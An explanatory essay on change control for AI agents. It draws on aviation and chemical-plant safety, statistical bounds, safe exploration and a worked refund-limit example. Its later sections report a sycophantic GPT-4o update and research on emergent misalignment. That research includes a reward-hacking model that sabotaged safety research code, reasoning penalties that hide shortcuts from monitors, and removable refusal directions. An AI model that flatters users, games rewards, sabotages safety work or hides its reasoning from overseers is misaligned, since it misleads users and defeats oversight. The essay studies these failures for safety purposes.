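After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 500 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company needs about 47,000 trials in total to show the same rate.

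For RVSM, the same formula gives 3/(5 × 10⁻⁹), or 600 million flight hours without a collision. Ladkin's figures imply about 16 million flight hours a year over Europe, so accumulating them would take almost 38 years. Ladkin's estimate is shorter because it requires less certainty.

The bound assumes independent trials. If a company generates 30,000 test conversations by rewording 300 basic stories, the agent may handle all versions of a story the same way. The test is then closer to 300 trials, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

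The trials must also resemble future use. A clean record on refunds of up to $50 provides little evidence about $100 refunds, because the larger amount may attract different customers. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster and the agent pays 5% of those. It makes a bad payment once in 20,000 requests. If the higher limit attracts ten times as many fraudsters, the rate becomes 1 in 2,000, even though the agent is as good at spotting them as before. The evidence on the Trent 1000 engine had a similar gap, because routine flights don't run an engine for hours at the high thrust of a diversion.

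Checking the data repeatedly also weakens the bound, just as repeated attempts can get an unsafe update through a fixed test. If the company will relax a constraint after any month with 30,000 clean trials, an agent that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten months. To keep the total chance at 5%, the company can limit each test's chance of error to 0.5%, which raises the requirement to about 53,000 clean trials a month. It could also use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds designed to hold simultaneously, however often the company checks the data. These bounds are wider at first, but they let the company stop testing at any time.

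### Safe exploration

Two algorithms from 2015 relax a limit as evidence accumulates. They come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions, and on the related problem of choosing good settings by experiment.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and tries new ones only when its data show that they should be safe too. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates unmeasured values from nearby measurements, provides an estimate μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for each setting *x*. The original method keeps a score above a minimum. For a loss that must stay below a maximum *h*, the upper bound is

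*u*(*x*) = μ(*x*) + βσ(*x*).

The method adds a new setting *x*′ to the safe set if some setting *x* already in the set satisfies

*u*(*x*) + *L*|*x*′ − *x*| ≤ *h*,

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the loss can change between settings. The multiplier β is large enough for the bounds to hold at every setting and every step together with a chosen probability, such as 95%, so repeated looks don't weaken the guarantee.

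Suppose the refund company can tolerate losses of $500 a day and knows that each extra dollar on the limit adds at most $8 to daily losses. At the present limit of $50, the upper bound on daily losses is $300. The company can safely try limits up to $50 + ($500 − $300)/8 = $75.

| Limit tested | Upper bound on daily loss | Highest limit now considered safe |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $300 | $75 |
| $75 | $380 | $90 |
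| $90 | $460 | $95 |

The steps become smaller as the losses approach $500. After the third test, the company has no evidence that $100 is safe, so it should stop at $95 unless more data lower the bound.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the starting point is safe, the measurement noise is as expected, the environment stays the same, and losses change no faster than *L*. The last one is doubtful here. If a gang of fraudsters ignores anything below $80, losses could jump between $75 and $90, and the calculation would not predict the jump.

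Engineers have had the same trouble in practice. In *Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization and Its Ramifications for Control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe point out that most implementations replace the proven bounds with rules of thumb. The bounds also require a measure of the function's complexity that engineers can't reliably determine from what they know. The paper's simulations show that these problems can lead to unsafe trials. The safety of its alternative depends only on a known limit to how fast the function can change, which is easier to judge but still has to be right.

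*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that take many actions in a row. The agent has a cautious policy, or way of choosing actions, already known to be safe. It explores using a learned model of its environment and returns to the cautious policy when a pessimistic prediction shows that continuing might break the safety limit. For the refund agent, the cautious policy would be to ask a supervisor.

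### High-confidence policy improvement

SafeOpt learns by trying new settings. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) instead uses records from the old policy to judge a new one before anyone runs it. The method chooses a candidate using one part of the data and tests it on the rest, so a policy can't pass merely because it fits the data used to choose it.

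Each record *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions divided by the probability that the old one would. Multiplying the weight by the recorded result *R*ᵢ gives *Y*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, and the average of these values estimates how well the new policy would perform. One version of the test accepts the new policy only if

mean(*Y*) − *t* × *s*/√*n* ≥ the required performance,

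where *s* is the standard deviation of the *Y* values and *t* is about 1.645 for 95% confidence in a large sample. If no candidate passes, the old policy stays.

Suppose the present refund policy is worth $1.00 per request to the company, after subtracting staff time and bad payments. From records of 1,000 requests, the company estimates that a new policy would be worth $2.00 per request, with a standard deviation of $20. The lower bound is 2.00 − 1.645 × 20/√1,000 = $0.96, which is below $1.00, so the new policy fails even though its estimated value is twice as high. If 2,000 requests gave the same average and spread, the bound would be $1.26 and the policy would pass. A company that plans to test at both points should use a stricter *t*, because a second test gives a worse policy another chance to pass by luck.

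The method assumes that the records are independent, that the environment stays the same and that the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new one might take. A hard constraint breaks the last assumption. If the agent was never allowed to pay $80 without confirmation, the old policy's probability of doing so is zero, and calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. Even millions of old records can't show what would happen if the agent made these payments without confirmation. The company could instead let the agent pay a random 10% of such requests without confirmation, and give each of those records a weight of 10 when estimating what would happen if the agent paid them all that way.

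Later work applies similar tests to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train a model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of harm below a limit. The model then passes a separate test only if an upper bound on its average harm is low enough. Another model scores the harm, so the guarantee covers only those scores, not harms the scoring model misses. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it, given the risk the user will accept.

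### When the environment shifts

All these guarantees apply to the conditions that produced the data. If customers change their behavior, a limit that SafeOpt marked as safe may no longer be safe, and the algorithm won't remove it until new measurements arrive. A policy that passed its test last month may now perform worse than the one it replaced.

The FAA deals with part of this problem by dropping engine data after 12 months, but a 12-month average responds slowly. If a fleet's shutdown rate jumps from 0.01 to 0.04 and its flying hours stay the same, the average after three months is only 0.0175. A shorter window would react sooner but produce more false alarms. Airlines therefore have to report each shutdown on an ETOPS airplane within 96 hours and investigate its cause, whatever the average is.

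When a company gives an AI agent a new model or tool, it knows about the change in advance and should restart the count of clean trials. A shift among customers is harder to detect. The company can compare recent requests with those in the trials, for example by size, type of product and age of account. If it finds a large difference, it can return to the previous limit while it investigates.

### Harms too rare to count

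Some harms are so serious that the acceptable rate is too low to verify by testing. Suppose a company wants an agent to leak its customer database less than once in 10 million tasks. To show this, it would need 30 million trials without a leak. At 10,000 tasks a day, that would take more than eight years, and the company would replace the model many times before then.

Averages can also hide such a harm. If a new policy causes a $100,000 loss once in 100,000 requests, the average cost is $1 per request. But a sample of 2,000 requests has a 98% chance of containing no such loss. The sample would then underestimate both the average cost and the standard deviation, so a pass on the test above could give false confidence.

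Aviation gets around this by counting more common events that could lead to the rare one, such as single engine failures and aircraft at the wrong height. An AI company could count how often the agent tries to read records it doesn't need, and how often the filter misses a test message containing customer data. Multiplying the two rates estimates the leak rate only if the agent and the filter fail independently. The calculation also omits any route to a leak that nobody has thought of. The count would be useless for an agent that behaves well only during testing, because its trials would not resemble its later use.

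Where counting can't settle the question, the company should limit the damage the agent can do. If the agent can read only one customer's record at a time and no more than 200 a day, it can't leak the whole database in an afternoon, however its model behaves. A company that can't impose such a limit has no statistical basis for removing the constraint and would need some other strong argument.

### Raising an agent's limit in stages

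The refund limit is easier to relax, because each mistake is small and an auditor can find it. Suppose the company wants to move from $50 to $100 and will accept at most one wrong refund in 200. It could use these stages:

| Stage | Refunds the agent pays without confirmation | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50; for larger ones it records its decision and a supervisor makes the real one | The recorded decisions on refunds of $50 to $75 |
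| 2 | Also a random 10% of those between $50 and $75 | The refunds it paid in that range |
| 3 | All up to $75, and a random 10% of those between $75 and $100 | The refunds it paid in the higher range |
| 4 | All up to $100 | None, but audits continue |

The company decides three times whether to move to the next stage. To keep the total chance of moving on wrongly at 5%, it can allow a chance of about 1.7% each time. The agent then needs to get about 820 refund decisions in a row right at each stage. But a good agent that makes a mistake once in 1,000 refunds would pass this test only 44% of the time. Checking 1,550 refund decisions and allowing up to two mistakes gives the same protection, and the good agent would pass about 80% of the time. The company must choose the test before it sees the results.

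Stage 1 is the safest but provides the weakest evidence. It shows whether the agent makes the right decision on today's requests, but fraudsters have no reason to change their behavior while a supervisor still checks every large refund. The 10% stages show how customers respond when some of those checks disappear. But a fraudster who succeeds one time in ten may not bother, and more may come once the agent pays refunds without any of those checks. The audit rate in stage 4 should therefore start high and fall gradually.

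Each stage also needs a rule for returning to the previous limit, such as after three wrong refunds in a week or after the same trick works twice. The second condition matters because both failures have the same cause, and the next customer can use the trick immediately. The payment service should be able to restore the previous limit without waiting for a meeting. Raising the limit again would then require an explanation of what went wrong and a new set of trials.

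## Checks before a change takes effect and monitoring afterwards

An approved change can still cause harm if someone installs it incorrectly or if the hazard review underestimated the risk. Companies check for installation errors before start-up, then compare the results with the review's predictions once the change is in use.

### The pre-startup safety review

At an American chemical plant, the last check before start-up is the pre-startup safety review. OSHA requires one for every new facility. A modified facility needs one if the change is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information, such as its diagrams, relief-valve design or temperature limits. Before any highly hazardous chemical enters a modified process, the employer must confirm that:

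- the equipment matches its design specifications;
- adequate procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place;
- the change has met the management-of-change requirements; and
- everyone who operates the process has completed their training.

At Nypro, this review would have stopped at the first item, because the bypass had no specification beyond a chalk drawing.

The employer must also record when each operator received training and how it checked that the operator understood it, so an email announcing a new procedure wouldn't be enough.

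A new operating procedure may not need a pre-startup review if it leaves the written safety information unchanged. Copying this gap for AI agents would be a mistake, because so many of their constraints are text. Every relaxation of a constraint should be checked before it takes effect.

The check should first confirm that the deployed agent matches the version people reviewed. Someone may have edited the instructions after approval, or tested the agent with a filter that is switched off in the live system. A program can compute cryptographic hashes of the instructions, settings and list of tools, and refuse to launch the agent unless they match the approved ones. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of a file does. A company that rents its model can record the version name, but has to trust the developer not to change the model behind it.

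Matching files don't prove that the constraints work. In April 2023 the US Army fitted a Black Hawk helicopter with a new transponder, a device that reports an aircraft's position by radio. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American transport accident investigator, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that at least one setting was probably wrong from the start, so the device never broadcast the helicopter's position. A required check after installation should have revealed the fault but did not. Investigators found it after the helicopter collided with an airliner 21 months later, although it didn't contribute to the accident.

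For the refund agent, staff could use test accounts on the live system to confirm that a $100 refund goes through and a $101 refund waits for a supervisor. They should also ask the fraud team which refunds will no longer reach it, to check that the team understands the change.

### Comparing results with the prediction

In air traffic control, reviewers write a monitoring plan for each hazard before the change takes effect. The FAA wants each plan to include safety performance targets, which are measurable goals for checking whether the residual risk is as low as the reviewers predicted. Even a low-risk hazard needs at least one target.

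The target should be something that can show the prediction was wrong before the worst outcome happens. For example, reviewers might count how often vehicles stray onto taxiways rather than count collisions. If nobody collects the necessary data, starting to collect it becomes a condition of the change. The plan must also explain how staff will notice harm to neighboring systems.

Whoever accepted the risk remains its owner, but may have someone else do the monitoring. How long the monitoring lasts depends on the hazard. Air traffic controllers may get used to a new procedure quickly, but checking a new separation standard, such as one that halves the vertical distance between aircraft, can take years.

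At each interval, staff compare the current risk with the predicted risk. If the current risk is higher, the protections may not be working, the first estimate may have been wrong, or the change may have had unintended consequences or exposed a new hazard. The risk's owner must then accept the higher risk or reconvene the reviewers. If the prediction holds, the change becomes part of the normal system and the baseline for later changes, but monitoring continues.

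A company monitoring an AI agent needs enough data to distinguish a good result from a bad one. Suppose the company predicts one wrong refund in 200 under the higher limit, and wants to know if the true rate is one in 50. On average, 400 audited refunds would include two wrong ones at the predicted rate and eight at the worse rate. If the company treats five or more as a warning, it has about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the worse rate. With 1,000 of the larger refunds a month, reaching 400 would take eight months if the company audited one in 20, but one month if it audited two in five, so it should audit heavily at first.

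### The collision near Reagan airport

Once a procedure becomes normal, people may stop asking whether it is still safe. Helicopter Route 4 followed the east bank of the Potomac River past Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, at no more than 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed the same stretch of river, but only 5 to 7% of northbound arrivals used that runway.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a controller asked the crew of an American Airlines regional jet to switch to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk was flying south along the river and would soon join Route 4. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight, but had probably identified the wrong airplane. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet, killing all 67 people on board.

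Homendy said an airplane on the normal approach would pass about 75 feet above a helicopter flying along the shoreline at 200 feet, the altitude limit for that segment of the route. But the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, which was possible even if every part met its specification. A pilot whose altimeter showed 200 feet would then be at about 300 feet, above the airplane's path. From January 2024 to January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on that segment exceeded the limit at some point.

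According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the FAA first published the helicopter chart in 1986. It later adjusted some altitudes but never significantly changed the route structure. Meanwhile, takeoffs and landings by larger airliners rose from about 175,000 in 1991 to 294,000 in 2024.

An FAA order required an annual review of the chart, but the FAA couldn't provide records of any, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone was doing them. A review might still have approved the route, because the FAA's criteria mentioned the turbulence behind large airplanes but didn't require vertical separation from approach paths. The NTSB has since recommended adding that requirement.

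After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members recalled repeating the proposal over the years and getting little response, though the NTSB could find no records of the requests or any replies. The group later proposed marking three collision "hotspots" on the chart, including the site of the 2025 accident. The FAA declined because it used that term for places on the ground.

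The FAA also had data on close encounters. WTOP's *NTSB makes urgent recommendation to partially shut down helicopter route* (2025) reports 15,214 "close proximity events" from October 2021 to December 2024. Homendy testified that FAA staff who checked automated reports of risky encounters looked mainly for rule violations. They classified none of 874 reports from June 2022 to May 2025 as near collisions, even though pilots and controllers had reported close calls in that period.

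On the night of the accident, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, although enough staff were present to divide the work. Supervisors had once been required to log when and why they combined the two jobs, but a 2023 change to the tower's procedures removed this rule. The NTSB concluded that supervisors then became less likely to consider the risk of combining them. The rule had been a safeguard, although removing it probably looked like a reduction in paperwork.

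NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists first, in its probable cause, the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach path, followed by the agency's failure to review routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations for reducing the risk. The other causes include overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, the helicopter crew's failure to do so, the tower's workload and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. A yearly review could not have prevented all of these, but moving the route would probably have kept the aircraft apart despite them. The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025.

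### Reviewing standing constraints

A company should give each of an agent's standing constraints and permissions an owner and a review date. OSHA requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum for an agent too, in addition to the full review after every model upgrade.

The reviewer should measure what happens in practice. For Route 4, that would have meant counting flights above 200 feet. For the refund agent, it means checking the total customers receive, including store credit and split payments. The reviewer should also ask what has changed since the last review, and read the warnings and rejected proposals from that period. Managers should answer every proposal to tighten a constraint in writing, so that the next reviewer knows someone was worried and why the company did not act.

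If a review is overdue, a permission should lapse but a limit should stay in force. If limits lapsed too, the company could lose a safeguard just because nobody had time to review it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update had done well in its tests, but the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

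OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

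A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are

frank: 0.8 − 0.3*w*; flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*.

The flattering answer wins once *w* exceeds one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to *w* would therefore be harmless separately, but would reward flattery when combined.

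Training had weakened the model's tendency to follow OpenAI's Model Spec, which still discouraged flattery. Nobody had proposed changing that rule. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model's behavior clearly contradicted the document.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
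| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behavior "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The user trial was a weak check because such trials partly measure thumbs-up ratings. The new reward signal used the same kind of feedback, so a model that has learned to please users will do well in such a trial.

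OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to choose between their doubts and the favorable results, and it released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI could have turned the doubt into a test, since blocking every update that feels odd to someone would also stop many good ones. For instance, testers could have described a sensible plan and a reckless one, and checked whether the model praised both.

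OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the model's written instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and The Decoder (2025) reported that paying users would follow later on Tuesday.

OpenAI then said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Because it had not announced this update in advance, it also promised to announce even subtle ones and explain their known limitations.

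These changes address the main failures, but OpenAI didn't specify who could block a release or how serious a doubt had to be to justify blocking it. Without a named person and a threshold, OpenAI could again dismiss a vague warning because the numbers look good.

### Limited release and stop conditions

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. OpenAI's trial shows that this works only if the company measures the right things. It should also decide beforehand what would stop the release, since people find it harder to stop once they have announced a new feature. For the refund agent, the conditions might be:

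| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent pays more than $100 without confirmation | The payment service restores the $50 limit immediately |
| Audits find five wrong refunds among the first 400 | The risk's owner restores the old limit and reconvenes the reviewers |
| Two employees independently report similar odd behavior | The release goes no further until someone has tested for it |

The last condition gives people's impressions a definite effect without letting one vague complaint cancel the update.

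The company also has to keep the previous version working, including the old model, instructions and settings, and the tools and databases in a form the old version can still use. If the developer plans to retire the old model, the company needs another fallback, such as sending all refunds to supervisors. Staff should practice and time the rollback before release.

### What rollback cannot undo

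Rolling back an update changes what an agent does next, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The company may be able to recover a wrong refund, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has given it to a stranger. If the agent revealed a password, staff must replace it.

Advice can also have lasting effects. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder, asked the updated ChatGPT for affirmations, and received lines celebrating hunger. Someone with the disorder might have acted on that reply before OpenAI restored the old version.

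Stored memories can carry a problem into the restored version. OpenAI found that in some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. If a faulty refund agent writes the note "trusted customer, no need to check returns", the old version may read it after the rollback and skip the check. The company should label every memory with the version that wrote it, so that staff can find and remove the suspect ones. The same label on payments and messages would show which customers to contact.

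Delaying an action can make it easier to reverse. If payments wait an hour before leaving the company, staff can cancel those still in the queue. But the delay helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and OpenAI took about two days to notice one. For actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending private records outside the company, requiring human confirmation is safer than relying on rollback.

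### Editing a permission and retraining a model

The speed of a rollback depends on where the constraint is stored. A change to a permission setting normally applies from the agent's next action, and restoring the old value reverses it just as quickly. A new written instruction applies to new conversations, but a conversation already under way may still contain the old text.

Retraining is slower and less exact. A model that learned to send every refund above $50 to a supervisor may keep doing so after the company retrains it for a $100 limit. Retraining can also loosen rules that nobody meant to change, so the agent might become more lenient about late returns. Tests therefore have to check that the old rule is gone and that the other rules still hold. If the tests fail, the company should reload the model it saved before retraining, because further training to reverse the change may not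 restore the earlier behavior.

These differences affect the order of the steps. To relax a constraint, the company should retrain and test the model while a permission setting still blocks the new action, and change the setting last. To tighten one, it should change the setting first, so that the agent can't take the forbidden action during retraining.

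## How well change control has worked and where AI differs

The law has required American chemical plants to manage changes since 1992. The record since then is good evidence that poor change control contributes to accidents, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents good change control prevents.

### Accident databases

Estimates of the share of accidents that involve poor change control run from under 1% to 80%, largely because researchers count in different ways.

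The lowest figure comes from eMARS, the EU's database of major chemical accidents. *Practical experience with Management of Change* (Laughland, 2018) reports that only four of 891 entries covering 1979 to 2017 explicitly concerned MOC. In all four, nobody had used an MOC procedure. Laughland's firm read more than 100 of the entries, judged the information generally very poor and found the total of four hard to believe. A search can't identify a change that preceded an accident if the report doesn't mention it.

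In *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017) assigned 1,633 causes to 630 accidents between 1990 and 2015 from American, European, Japanese and German databases. MOC failures made up 149 of these causes, or 9.1%, ranking sixth behind hazard analysis, operating procedures, employee participation, training and equipment maintenance. Because most accidents had several causes, MOC failures could have been involved in as many as 149 of the 630 accidents, or 24%.

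Almost half of the 149 failures involved requested changes, such as a modification to raise production. Another 31% followed a breakdown, when staff were in a hurry to restart, and 10% involved temporary changes.

Piong and colleagues repeat the 80% figure, which is about large accidents, from an earlier paper. Their own count doesn't support it, though large accidents may involve more failures of every kind.

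Two American studies put MOC lower on the list. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) examined 79 incidents, some from CSB investigations and the rest from companies' internal files. MOC was not among the nine leading factors, which were led by design, preventive maintenance and safeguards. *From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) assigned one main cause to each of 81 incidents reported to the CSB between 2020 and 2025. Equipment integrity accounted for 22, human and organizational factors for 19 and operating procedures for 11, which leaves at most 29 for MOC and all the other categories combined. The CSB had summarized these incidents without fully investigating them, so an earlier change could easily have gone unmentioned.

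The categories also overlap. Al-Douri and colleagues note in their definition of "design" that later modifications often introduce the unintended hazards. A researcher could correctly file Flixborough under design, because the bypass was badly designed, or under MOC, because nobody reviewed it. The EU Joint Research Centre's guide for inspectors (2017) attributes a "vast portion" of chemical accidents to changes that companies failed to screen or analyze, but gives no number. Together, these studies suggest that poor change control is a common contributor to accidents but rarely the only one.

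### Inspections and audits

After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, OSHA inspected refineries across the country between 2007 and 2011. It issued 92 citations for management of change (MOC), 9% of the total, and OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists MOC among the five areas the agency cited most. Of the 92, 39 were for failing to establish or implement an MOC procedure, some 15 years after the rule requiring one appeared.

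Citations are a poor measure of safety because they depend on how hard inspectors look. According to Primatech's *Refinery and Pilot Chemical NEP Citations* (2013), OSHA averaged 11.2 process-safety citations per inspection in the refinery program, 8.4 in a trial program for chemical plants and 2.3 in other inspections before 2007. The refinery inspections typically took about 1,000 hours. In the year to September 2024, SAFTENG's *OSHA's data on 1910.119 October 2023 through September 2024* lists 344 citations from 87 inspections, or about four each. These figures alone don't show whether plants had improved or inspections had become shorter.

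A clean inspection can also mislead. In November 2022 a refinery in Martinez, California, released 20 to 24 tons of catalyst dust over the neighboring community while restarting a unit. County inspectors later spent about 310 hours on the unit's safety programs, including MOC. Contra Costa Health's *Fluid Catalytic Cracking Unit Safety Inspection Report* (2023) records no regulatory violation. The refinery had restarted the unit with its electrostatic precipitators, which normally catch the dust, switched off. This precaution had become common practice after the Torrance explosion, but it removed the protection against a dust release.

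Audits give a closer view of how companies manage changes. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates American offshore oil and gas, requires each operator to hire an accredited auditor every three years. BSEE (2024) analyzed 50 audits from 2020 to 2023 and reported that 49% had at least one MOC deficiency and 11% had a good MOC practice. Auditors recorded 22 MOC deficiencies, down from 43 across 52 audits in the previous round. Even so, the agency saw stalled progress in MOC and four other areas.

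Most operators had a written procedure but didn't follow it consistently. They approved changes without telling the people affected, left diagrams out of date, failed to confirm that staff had completed the required actions, and replaced personnel without a review. Many of the corrections they proposed were superficial, such as fixing a document an auditor had found wrong without asking why it was wrong. Half of the 48 drilling rigs active in early 2023 had never been audited.

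Laughland found similar faults in audits of individual plants: no clear definition of a change, no training for the people who use the procedure, and no reliable way to track unfinished work. Staff complained that they needed signatures from several departments for every change, however small, and wanted to "get the job done". Requiring extra signatures may therefore make a procedure less safe if it leads people to avoid the procedure. Backlogs can be cleared, though. One company cut its uncompleted MOCs from 120 to zero after it began tracking them.

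A task can be closed on time and still be done badly. *Auditing MOC*, a presentation to chemical engineers, argues that auditors must check whether reviewers identified the hazards, and recommends auditors with a strong technical background. For an AI agent, that would mean picking a few approved changes and redoing their hazard reviews from scratch.

### Accidents that did not happen

None of these studies counts the accidents that MOC prevented, and none compares similar plants with and without it. Without such a comparison, the same accident figures can be consistent with MOC working well or doing nothing.

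Suppose an industry has 180 accidents a year from other causes.

| | Effective procedure | Useless procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous changes proposed | 100 | 20 |
| Stopped by reviewers | 80 | 0 |
| Accidents from changes | 20 | 20 |
| Share of all accidents | 10% | 10% |

Primatech describes a study of 68 incidents that the CSB investigated, about 40% of which occurred in processes covered by OSHA's process-safety rule. Researchers can't tell from that share whether covered processes are safer without also knowing how many processes of each kind exist and how dangerous they are to begin with. The CSB also chooses which incidents to investigate, and it is more likely to choose severe ones.

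The best evidence for MOC comes from investigations of individual accidents. Investigators of the Flixborough explosion and the 737 MAX crashes identified the missing analysis and explained how it would have exposed the danger. These cases show that a review could have worked, but not how often reviewers in ordinary companies find a dangerous change among many routine requests.

An AI company could directly measure how often its reviewers catch dangerous changes. Over a year, it could slip 20 deliberately dangerous proposals into the normal review queue, with a block that prevents anyone from implementing them. If reviewers caught 16, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 94%. This range is wide, but it is a better estimate of reviewers' performance than chemical plants can get from accident statistics.

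### Trained constraints are not separate parts

The industrial record applies to AI only as far as an AI agent resembles a plant. An engineer who replaces a valve can usually work out which other equipment it will affect. Developers can't work out in the same way which other behaviors training will affect, because training adjusts numbers that the model also uses for unrelated tasks.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues tested how far the effects of a narrow change can spread. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. It gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared in a second version of the training data, where the code was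 equally insecure but the user asked for it for a computer security class. The harm therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported harmful answers up to 50% of the time in some models.

The effect doesn't require code or a large model. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Afterwards, up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters.

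Anthropic researchers found something similar in conditions closer to real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and in 12% of trials it also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers trained on the same tasks with one added line saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehavior went away.

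These experiments used harmful examples or rewarded cheating, and a company that retrains an agent to accept larger refunds would do neither, so the risk from ordinary retraining is probably much smaller. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that even training on common, harmless datasets made models somewhat more willing to answer dangerous requests. The damage may also be easy to repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that a few hundred good examples restored a model's normal behavior. However, a team that changed only the refund rule may test only refunds and miss the damage.

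A mistake in the training setup could also do damage. Suppose engineers want to penalize a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks, but accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The model might then take as many shortcuts as before but mention fewer of them in its reasoning, and a team that counted only those mentions would mistake this for success.

Such a mistake would weaken a safeguard that nobody had proposed to change. Engineers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehavior, and the penalty would make that reasoning less informative. The Flixborough bypass similarly disabled relief valves that nobody had touched. A second engineer could catch the error in a pre-startup check by confirming, before training begins, which part of the model's output each reward and penalty applies to. After training, testers should count the shortcuts in the model's actions and compare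 that count with what the model wrote.

The best response to this difficulty is to keep critical constraints outside the model. For example, staff can change a refund limit in the payment service without affecting how the agent treats late returns. This works for actions that ordinary software can recognize, such as payments, deletions and file access, but poorly for constraints that require judgment, such as "don't mislead the customer" or "don't help someone write malicious software". A filter can enforce some of those, but it is usually a trained model too. A company can still retrain and test the filter separately from the agent, so that a mistake in one doesn't automatically spread to the other.

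### No drawing of the model

A reviewer at a chemical plant can see from a diagram which vessels a relief valve protects. Nobody can draw an equivalent diagram for a model's refusal to write malicious software, although researchers have begun work on one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues examined 13 open models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity on which refusal largely depended. When they suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. This shows that a trained constraint can be roughly located inside a model and that it can be fragile, since anyone with access to the weights can remove it.

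Tracing how a model reaches a particular answer is harder. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) mapped the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to produce its answers. It reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, whereas a plant would not be allowed to start up with diagrams for only a quarter of its pipes.

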